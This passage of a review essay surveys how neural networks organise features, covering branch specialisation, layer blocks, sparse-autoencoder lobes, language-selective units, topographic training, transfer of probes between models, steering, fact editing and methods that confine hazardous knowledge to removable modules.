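*Branch Specialization* (2021), by Chelsea Voss, Chris Olah and colleagues, reports similar divisions in InceptionV1, an image classifier with four branches in most layers. In one early layer, all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the detectors were placed at random among the layer's units, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 100 million. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of 480 units, which is even less likely by chance.

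This null model assumes that features are placed independently, which is doubtful for curves, circles and spirals because they share many of the same parts. If these features tended to form together, they could all end up in that branch about one time in five. The calculation is therefore strong evidence that related features cluster, but not that their branch is predictable.

The specialised branches also have larger filters than the others, covering 5 × 5 positions in the image. Voss and colleagues doubt that filter size is the whole explanation, because the 5 × 5 branch specialised in colour in one layer and in curves in the next. But Bozoukov (2025) reports that in five later layers of the same network, similar features tend to recur in branches with the same filter size. This makes filter size look more important, although the evidence is a set of examples, not a statistical test.

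Voss and colleagues suggest that branches specialise through a feedback loop. Once the first half of a branch contains a few curve detectors, training can most easily build more complex curve features in the second half, which in turn make further curve detectors useful in the first half. The group also looked for the main patterns in the connection strengths between the first two layers of networks without branches. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones. Branches may therefore reveal a division that training would produce anyway, but the group did not compare these patterns with those in shuffled weights.

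In a mixture of experts, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) contrasts this design, which needs special techniques to make each expert specialise, with AlexNet, whose branches specialised without any routing. In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an open language model, found that texts on different subjects, such as biology and philosophy, mostly went to the same experts in similar proportions. The routing seemed to depend more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code.

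### Blocks of similar layers

In some large image classifiers, many consecutive layers have nearly the same representation, as measured by centred kernel alignment. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, trained such networks repeatedly from different initial weights. The block of similar layers appeared each time, but its representation differed greatly between training runs.

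The group traced both facts to a few images that evoked unusually large activity. An image that evokes 30 times the typical activity contributes about 900 times as much to the variance, so a few such images can determine the main component of a layer's responses. These images had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another. A plain blue picture strongly activated the first network's hidden layers and a plain white picture did not, while the second network showed the reverse.

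Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by removing images rather than by comparing the block with a shuffled null model. When they removed the 10% of images that contributed most to the main component, the block disappeared in all three runs of one network. In one of those runs, removing 1% was enough.

Blocks appear when a network is large relative to its training set. An experimenter can therefore predict that a block will form, but not which property of the images will dominate it. Cortical areas are more regular, because they recur in both position and function. Blocks are also unnecessary for the task, since the group found a training method that removed them without making the network worse at classifying new images.

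### Features that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for larger groups in a dictionary of about 16,000 feature directions. A sparse autoencoder had learned these from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The group ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. For every pair of features, they calculated the phi coefficient,

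*φ* = (*m*₁₁*m*₀₀ − *m*₁₀*m*₀₁) / √[(*m*₁₁ + *m*₁₀)(*m*₀₁ + *m*₀₀)(*m*₁₁ + *m*₀₁)(*m*₁₀ + *m*₀₀)]

where *m*₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, *m*₀₀ the number in which neither is, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are independent, they should coincide in about 10 blocks, which gives *φ* = 0. If they coincide in 50, *φ* is 0.44.

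An algorithm then sorted the features into groups using only these coefficients. When the researchers asked for two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they asked for three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. They called the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

Features in the same lobe also tended to have similar directions, although the sorting had not used the directions. The lobes matched a separate grouping by direction more closely than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier also predicted each feature's lobe from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions.

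Those figures rule out chance but are a poor measure of how strong the relation is, because with 16,000 features even a modest relation is very far from the shuffled average. Both null models also remove every link between a feature's direction and when it is active, including the unsurprising one that features with nearly the same meaning are close together and often active in the same texts. Showing that lobes are a further level of organisation would require a null model that keeps these similarities between close neighbours and removes only the larger groups. The algorithm would also have returned two or three groups even if the features formed a smooth continuum, as *k*-means does with neurons.

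Li and colleagues do not explain why the lobes form. Perhaps all the features active in computer code share a component that marks the text as code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers another way related groups could arise, in which several dictionary entries each cover part of one continuous quantity, as place cells cover a room. Some groups may therefore be pieces of a single smooth structure rather than collections of separate concepts.

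### Units selective for language

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localiser, a short scan that compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to 18 language models. They presented 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, recorded every coordinate of the residual stream after each layer, and selected the coordinates that responded most reliably more to sentences than to non-words.

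In ten of the models, they then silenced the selected units and, for comparison, the same number of random ones. Silencing 0.125% of units impaired performance on three sets of language tests, with a standardised effect of 0.8 for the selected units and 0.1 for the random ones. When they silenced 1% and asked for a continuation of "The quick brown fox", one model mostly repeated the word "fool".

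The random units matched the selected ones in number but not in typical activity. For example, silencing one of the residual stream's few unusually large coordinates might disable a model regardless of what that coordinate represents. The stream also carries each coordinate from layer to layer, so the selected units are less independent than their number suggests. A stricter comparison would use random units with similar activity.

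People whose language areas are damaged can keep other abilities, often including arithmetic. A language model cannot show this separation in the same way, because a model that cannot process the words of a question fails every test that uses words.

The results were less consistent for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues used hard and easy arithmetic to select units for demanding reasoning, and stories about mistaken beliefs to select units for social reasoning. Silencing these units had the expected specific effect in three of ten models for demanding reasoning and four of ten for social reasoning. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the tests to 11 language models and five models that also process images, and adds the least active units as a second comparison. Silencing the least active units sometimes did more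 damage than silencing the selected ones. Silencing units chosen for mathematics often affected social reasoning more than silencing units chosen for social reasoning. The evidence for language-selective units is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these models are generally divided into separate mental abilities.

### A shared set of directions in the middle layers

A set of directions can share a role without having units of their own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports such a set in Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can use.

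For each word in the model's vocabulary, the group found the direction in each layer along which a small change most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts so that the direction would not depend on one context. To count how many word directions were active at once, they added them one at a time to a reconstruction of the layer's activity until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The count was typically about 25 in layers from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and near zero in the first third. Together, these directions explained at most 10% more of the variation than random directions did. In those middle and later layers, the most active word persisted across neighbouring tokens more than it did with shuffled positions.

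Interventions showed that this small share of the activity affects the model's answers. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active even though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 prompts with an unstated step like this, the group split the model's representation of that step into a part made from word directions and a remainder, and swapped each for the corresponding part of another concept's representation.

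| What the experimenters swapped | Prompts where the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The part made from word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | 6% |

The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance, so its effect was not simply due to its size.

Some processing did not depend on the word directions. When the group replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

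The method selects directions by their effect on words, which partly builds in their link to what the model can report. Their link to unspoken reasoning is more informative. The method also misses concepts that need more than one token, and may miss content in early layers. The group did not find that the rest of the model consists of the separate specialised modules that the theory proposes for the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the discovery as a subset of directions within a band of intermediate layers. A list of units could not identify this subset, because the word directions in that band together span most of the residual stream.

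### Giving units positions on a sheet

None of these groupings is a spatial map, because the units have no positions. Researchers can assign positions by placing a layer's units on an imaginary sheet, then adding a term to the training that rewards nearby units for responding alike. A common form of the resulting loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

*L* = *L*ₜₐₛₖ + *α* · ½[1 − corr(*r*ᵢⱼ, 1/(1 + *d*ᵢⱼ))]

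*L*ₜₐₛₖ measures errors on the task, *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the responses of units *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is their distance on the sheet. "Corr" is the correlation over many pairs of units, and *α* sets the weight of the spatial term, which is summed over the layers. The part after *α* is 0 if similarity rises in exact proportion to closeness, and 1 if it falls in exact proportion.

Suppose three units, A, B and C, lie in a row, one step apart. The correlation between their responses is 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.4 for A and C.

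| Order in the row | Correlation between similarity and closeness | Spatial term before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The network computes the same function with either order, so ordinary training (*α* = 0) favours neither. Any positive *α* favours the first, so the spatial term removes the symmetry that makes units in a layer interchangeable.

Rearranging the units on a sheet can make a map smoother without reducing accuracy, but only up to a point. A feature may resemble many others in different ways, and they cannot all be its neighbours on a two-dimensional sheet. Past that point, training can make the map smoother only by changing the features themselves, which may remove distinctions that the task needs.

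In 2024 Eshed Margalit, Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained image networks with a spatial loss of this kind. An early layer developed a map of orientation with pinwheels, like those in primate visual cortex, and a later layer developed patches that responded most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. The maps matched those of primates best when the spatial loss had a moderate weight, and they matched better when the network learned from unlabelled pictures than when it learned to name objects. Increasing the weight made the network less accurate at recognising objects but reduced the estimated length of the connections needed between its layers.

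The spatial loss directly rewards smooth maps, so the existence of clusters is not evidence for the theory. Map features that nobody had put into the loss, such as pinwheels in one layer and face patches in another, are better evidence.

*TopoLM* (2024) extends this approach to a language model that learns to predict the next token. Its units formed some clusters that responded more to sentences than to non-words and others that responded more to verbs or nouns, similar to clusters in human brain scans. The model did somewhat worse on a grammar test than the same model trained without the spatial term, and slightly better on a set of language-understanding tasks. Its clusters resemble the brain's mainly in their kinds and in how strongly the units group together, not in their exact positions.

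TopoNets, which Mayukh Deb, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues presented in 2025, apply the penalty to the weights instead of the responses. The method arranges a layer's weights on a sheet, blurs them, and penalises differences between the original and blurred versions. The group produced maps in both vision and language models with little loss of performance, although stronger smoothing generally reduced performance more.

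Together, these experiments suggest that spatial maps develop when distance is penalised. Long axons take up space, use energy and delay signals, whereas an ordinary artificial network can connect any two units in adjacent layers equally easily. The lack of a map in such a network is therefore not evidence that its features lack organisation. The experiments also do not show that brains have maps because they minimise a loss like this one, since a developmental rule that links neighbouring neurons' learning could produce similar maps.

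### Specialisation by modality

In many models that handle both images and text, one network converts the image into a list of vectors, and a language model then processes these alongside the words. It is unsurprising that the first network specialises in vision, since it receives only images.

A better test sends both kinds of input through the same layers. In 2022 Basil Mustafa and colleagues at Google did this with LIMoE, a mixture of experts that learned to match pictures with captions. Some experts came to process mostly image patches, others mostly words, and a few both, although nobody had assigned them these roles. But the group had to add training terms to control how the router distributed each kind of input, and these terms affected how many experts each kind received. Image patches and words also enter the model as very different vectors, which makes them easy to separate.

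Other designers build the separation into the network. Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Transformers in 2024. It gives text and images their own weights in each layer but lets them exchange information through attention, the operation that lets one token draw on others. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model of this kind needed only about 56% of the computation used by a fully shared model to match its performance. Separate weights can therefore be efficient, but this does not show that a shared network would divide itself in the same way.

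If two imposed pathways have the same design and their initial weights come from the same distribution, swapping their inputs before training should swap their specialities. In the rewired ferrets, by contrast, the auditory cortex did not develop a normal orientation map, so it may not have been fully interchangeable with the visual cortex.

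## What this means for interpreting artificial networks

Before training, nobody can say which units of a network, or which directions across them, will represent a particular concept. In a series of posts about brain-like AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the same is true of most of the human brain, and that this makes it hard to give any learning system a goal. He last revised the relevant post in January 2026.

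### From random wiring to goals

The argument has five steps.

1. Some circuits, such as the fly's Kenyon cells and the cerebellum's granule cells, combine their inputs at random on a small scale.
2. Neurons that receive signals from such a circuit cannot inherit connections that suit the meaning of each signal, so they have to learn them.
3. A brain region that works in this way begins by producing output that is useless to the animal, and becomes useful only through learning.
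4. No gene can therefore specify which neurons will represent a concept that the animal has yet to learn.
5. The designer of an AI system that learns in this way has the same problem. A goal such as curing Alzheimer's disease depends on concepts that the system doesn't have when the designer writes the code.

Byrnes calls this "learning from scratch" and thinks it describes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the human brain. The brainstem and hypothalamus are his main exceptions. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run. The cortex's learning rules and large-scale connections could all still be innate, so he does not claim that it is a blank slate, and his view is compatible with the predictable layout of cortical areas.

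Good evidence supports the first step in the fly, and it is plausible in the cerebellum and piriform cortex. The evidence from the neocortex is much weaker, although similarly tuned neurons in mouse V1 do not yet connect preferentially to each other when the eyes first open.

The second step has an exception in the fly, whose output neurons respond similarly across animals without learning. A randomly wired layer can therefore pass on a crude signal that evolution could use, though probably not the identity of a particular smell.

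Byrnes has other reasons for his view, including the similarity of circuits across the cortex. He says most of his confidence comes from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is difficult for anyone else to check.

### Tuning before experience

One commenter on the post objected that the cortex is already quite ordered before an animal has seen anything. Animals whose eyelids have never opened still have V1 neurons tuned to orientation, and the axons from their eyes already form a map. Neighbouring neurons in a map carry similar signals, so even random connections from a small patch of cortex would deliver a predictable kind of signal.

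Byrnes asked whether the tuning would appear without retinal waves, which he thinks may serve as training data before the eyes open. The commenter replied that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the visual cortex, and that mice with less coordinated waves have abnormal receptive fields. This evidence supports Byrnes's suggestion but weakens the contrast between learned and inherited structure. If genes shape the waves and the waves train the cortex, what the cortex learns first is partly predictable from the genes.

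The commenter also doubted that an animal has time to learn everything without a head start. As an example of a head start, they gave convolutional networks, which learn about images faster than more general networks because their design favours local patterns. Byrnes answered that these networks still begin with random weights, so a helpful design is compatible with learning from scratch. The commenter agreed, but did not accept that the brain inherits only its design and learning rules, with no information in its initial connections. The experiments on cortical development don't settle whether those connections carry inherited information.

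### Can genes refer to a learned concept?

Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, applied similar reasoning to human motives in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). People fear death, but they have to learn the concept, which probably forms in different neurons in different people. Turner infers that genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear. They can build circuits that respond to the senses, because the retina's output cells, for example, are in predictable places.

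Turner presents three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. Evolution may have found a method of locating learned concepts that engineers could also use, it may have found a method they could not copy, or genes may be unable to refer directly to most concepts. He favours the third. In August 2022 he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 3%.

Turner seems too confident in that figure, partly because of how he uses evidence from blindness. He considers whether concepts might form in predictable relative positions, where an innate circuit could find them. He objects that people born blind have very different functional areas, but their higher visual areas often keep their usual specialities, including those for bodies and faces. An innate circuit might therefore find the right region, although it would still encounter a mixture of neurons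 there.

Commenters suggested two ways in which genes could influence a learned concept without specifying its location in the brain. One relies on a crude innate detector. A newly hatched chick follows large moving things, which are usually its parents, and so learns to recognise and follow them in particular. If it sees a person first, it may follow the person instead. The other relies on signals from the body. Parts of the brain older than the cortex control hunger and fear, and the cortex learns to predict their signals. This links a learned concept, such as an armed stranger, to an innate fear response.

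Turner replied that the chick's detector responds to something the senses can pick up directly, and asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts. Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as "directly". In both proposals, genes provide a signal that tends to occur when the concept is relevant, and learning determines which neurons represent it. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique based on behaviour genetics, estimates that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, and that an adult's learned desires would take millions or billions.

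Engineers use the same indirect method when they train a network on labelled examples. It has the same weakness, since the network may learn something that merely accompanies the label.

### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

The units in a layer of an artificial network are interchangeable before training, so they are unpredictable even without a randomly wired layer like the fly's. Artificial networks also usually adjust all their layers by gradient descent, whereas the fly's input connections stay largely fixed and brains probably learn by other rules. Step 4 of Byrnes's argument therefore holds for artificial networks, but for a different reason.

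The practical difference between brains and artificial networks is greatest after training. An engineer can record every unit in an artificial network, copy the network, change any part of it and train it again, so a concept's location may be easy to find even if nobody could have predicted it. The weights of a typical language model also stay fixed while people use it, so its representations don't slowly drift like those in piriform cortex. Byrnes warns that a more brain-like AI would keep learning as it ran, so its developers would have to keep re-examining millions of learned concepts while less careful competitors skipped the checks.

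### What each reading method assumes

Methods for reading a network differ in how they expect it to assign features to units.

| Method | Where it assumes a feature lies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling single units | In one unit that does little else | The unit also responds to things nobody tested |
| Linear probe | Along one direction, across any number of units | The direction tracks something correlated with the feature |
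| Sparse autoencoder | Along one of many directions, few of them active at once | Another training run divides the activity differently |
| Mapping one model onto another | Along matching directions in both models | The models don't share the feature, or the map is too flexible |

A linear probe is a set of weights, trained on labelled examples, that turns a layer's activity into a score. A probe can detect a feature whether it occupies one unit or a thousand, so it works even if features are assigned to units arbitrarily. Someone has to think of the feature first, though, and collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this requirement, but large dictionaries trained on the same network often contain different features.

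Mapping methods make stronger assumptions. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes one version, in which different models use exactly the same features and each layer's activity is a linear mixture of them. Similar representational geometry makes this plausible for some features, but the low agreement between dictionaries for different models suggests that models don't share all of them.

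### Moving a probe to a retrained copy

Suppose a network has two units, and a probe recognises medical text by subtracting the second unit's activity from the first's. An engineer retrains the network from new random weights, and it learns the same geometry rotated by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*).

| Text | Original network | Retrained copy | Probe on original | Same probe on copy | Probe on copy after alignment |
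|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Sport | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The old probe now gives both texts the same score. The engineer repairs it without new examples of medical text by running some unrelated texts through both networks. A weather report produces (2, 0) in the original and (0, 2) in the copy, and a recipe produces (0, 1) in the original and (−1, 0) in the copy. The rotation that maps the copy's responses onto the original's turns (*u*, *v*) into (*v*, −*u*). After this rotation, the old probe works again.

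Changing the probe's weights would also work, as it did for the readout in the drift example. If *M* is the map from the copy to the original and *w* holds the probe's weights, the new weights are *M*ᵀ*w*. Both are 1 here, so the probe adds the copy's two units, which gives 2 for the medical text and −2 for the sport text.

Real networks behave in much the same way. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained from different initial weights. Aligning the networks with a rotation raised the agreement between same-numbered features from 0.005 to 0.902, where 1 is perfect, so most of the difference between the networks was a change of axes.

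*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a similar test of a sparse autoencoder on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the activity of the others less accurately than a constant average would. A rotation fitted to a single batch of text raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as expected where a network has no privileged axes. Explained variance depends mostly on the strongest components of the activity, so the result is weaker evidence about rare features.

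The choice of texts matters too. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) notes that a fitted rotation is well determined only for directions in which the calibration examples vary. If none of the texts varied along the direction for medicine, the map might not handle that direction correctly.

### Transfer between different models

A rotation also requires both spaces to have the same number of dimensions, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, so engineers often use a more general linear map for models of different sizes. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports such maps between every pair of five models. Given an item's activity in one model, a map identified the same item among 32 in the other between 70% and 97% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.

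Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted the maps between the models' representations on neutral text, without labels for either concept. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if a model's own probe ranked a true statement above a false one 90% of the time, where chance is 50%, a transferred probe that kept 85% of that 40-point advantage would do so 84% of the time.

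Probes for some subjects transfer less well. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers moved probes from Pythia-70m to a larger Pythia model, where they worked reasonably well on most datasets. The probes for identifying computer code and natural languages did poorly until the researchers retrained them on the larger model. The larger model therefore contained the information, but the map between the models had not transferred these probes accurately.

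More flexible maps can improve the fit, but they can also produce matches that mean little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses nonlinear maps to match the activity of language models to a simple algorithm for choosing the right name in a sentence. The match could be perfect even for a model with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the test used names that had not appeared during fitting, only the trained model still matched the algorithm.

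### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for steering, which means changing the model's behaviour. Suppose one unit responds to a concept plus some background fluctuation, and another responds only to the same fluctuation. The best probe for the concept subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's, which removes the fluctuation. But the concept's presence raises only the first unit, so an engineer who wants to imitate it should raise only that unit. Adding the probe's direction would also lower the second.

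Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions,

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*

where Δ*μ* is the difference between the average activity with and without the concept, and Σ describes how the activity varies within each group. *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* corrects strongly for that variation, as the probe in the example does, while a very large one leaves just the difference between the averages. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

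In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference between the averages as the best probes were. Steering directions also seemed to transfer less well than probes, keeping a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. But nine of those comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

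Directions for single words seem to transfer better between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that, in a late layer, vectors rotated from one model into another raised the probability of a target word about as much as the second model's own vectors did. A rotation matched or beat a more flexible linear map in 49 of 56 pairs of models. All language models produce words, so their directions for words may be more alike than their directions for an abstract property such as truthfulness.

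Knowing where a model stores a fact can also be little help in editing it. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues traced facts by disrupting a model's activity for the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, and then restoring the original activity one layer at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought back the right answer, and they edited facts by changing the weights in those layers. The next year Peter Hase and colleagues found that these traces barely predicted where an edit would work best. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, a fact's trace hardly improved their prediction of the edit's success.

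The two results are compatible because tracing shows where information passes in the unaltered model, while an edit can override that information at any of several points before the model answers. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch showed in 2025 that a successful edit is weak evidence of where information is located, since the best possible edits at random places could work as well as retraining the full model.

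Some kinds of localisation are more useful. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues found that edits were more robust to rephrasing and relearning when they targeted the components that look up facts about a subject. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that silencing particular attention heads can remove targeted capabilities. Those capabilities therefore depend on the heads, although the heads might only relay information that the model stores elsewhere.

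### Choosing where a network stores knowledge

Engineers can decide before training where a network will store knowledge of a subject, rather than searching for it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which Turner co-wrote, introduces a way to do this. During training, a mask blocks some of the weight updates from each example, so that examples about the chosen subject change only a chosen part of the network. Engineers need to know which examples are about the subject, but not how the network will represent it. They still can't predict which unit inside the chosen part will carry which feature.

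Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. They trained the model on some of the other articles with that part switched off, and on the rest normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

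This removed more biology than leaving the labelled articles out of the training data, probably because many other articles contain some biology too. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled examples on the same subject tend to update it as well. In a smaller bilingual model, training on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens added only as much knowledge of Spanish outside the reserved part as about a million tokens would in ordinary training.

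The removal was also hard to reverse. Retraining on biology took 350 steps to restore the Wikipedia model's knowledge, compared with 50 for a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. Shilov and colleagues' method needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. However, they measured prediction errors in small models and did not test dangerous abilities. They also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

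In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own small module in a larger model. One training run could then replace training five models on different selections of data. In models of up to five billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. When only half of the data had labels, a model with its modules switched off had learned as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model learns in 60% of its training. For a model trained on filtered data, the figure was 85%.

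The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them. But Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the largest models only once, and do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

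Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead move knowledge within existing mixture-of-experts models. They copy the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and update only the copies when training on hazardous text. They also train the original experts to work without the copies, then delete the copies.

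In one Qwen model, deleting them lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than three points. Some of the knowledge had stayed in the original experts and in parts of the network that the method doesn't move, so a clean-up step was needed. After that step, the model scored 32.4% on the biology test, and further training on ordinary data raised this to 42.8%. With the best competing method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Retraining on hazardous text would be a harder test.
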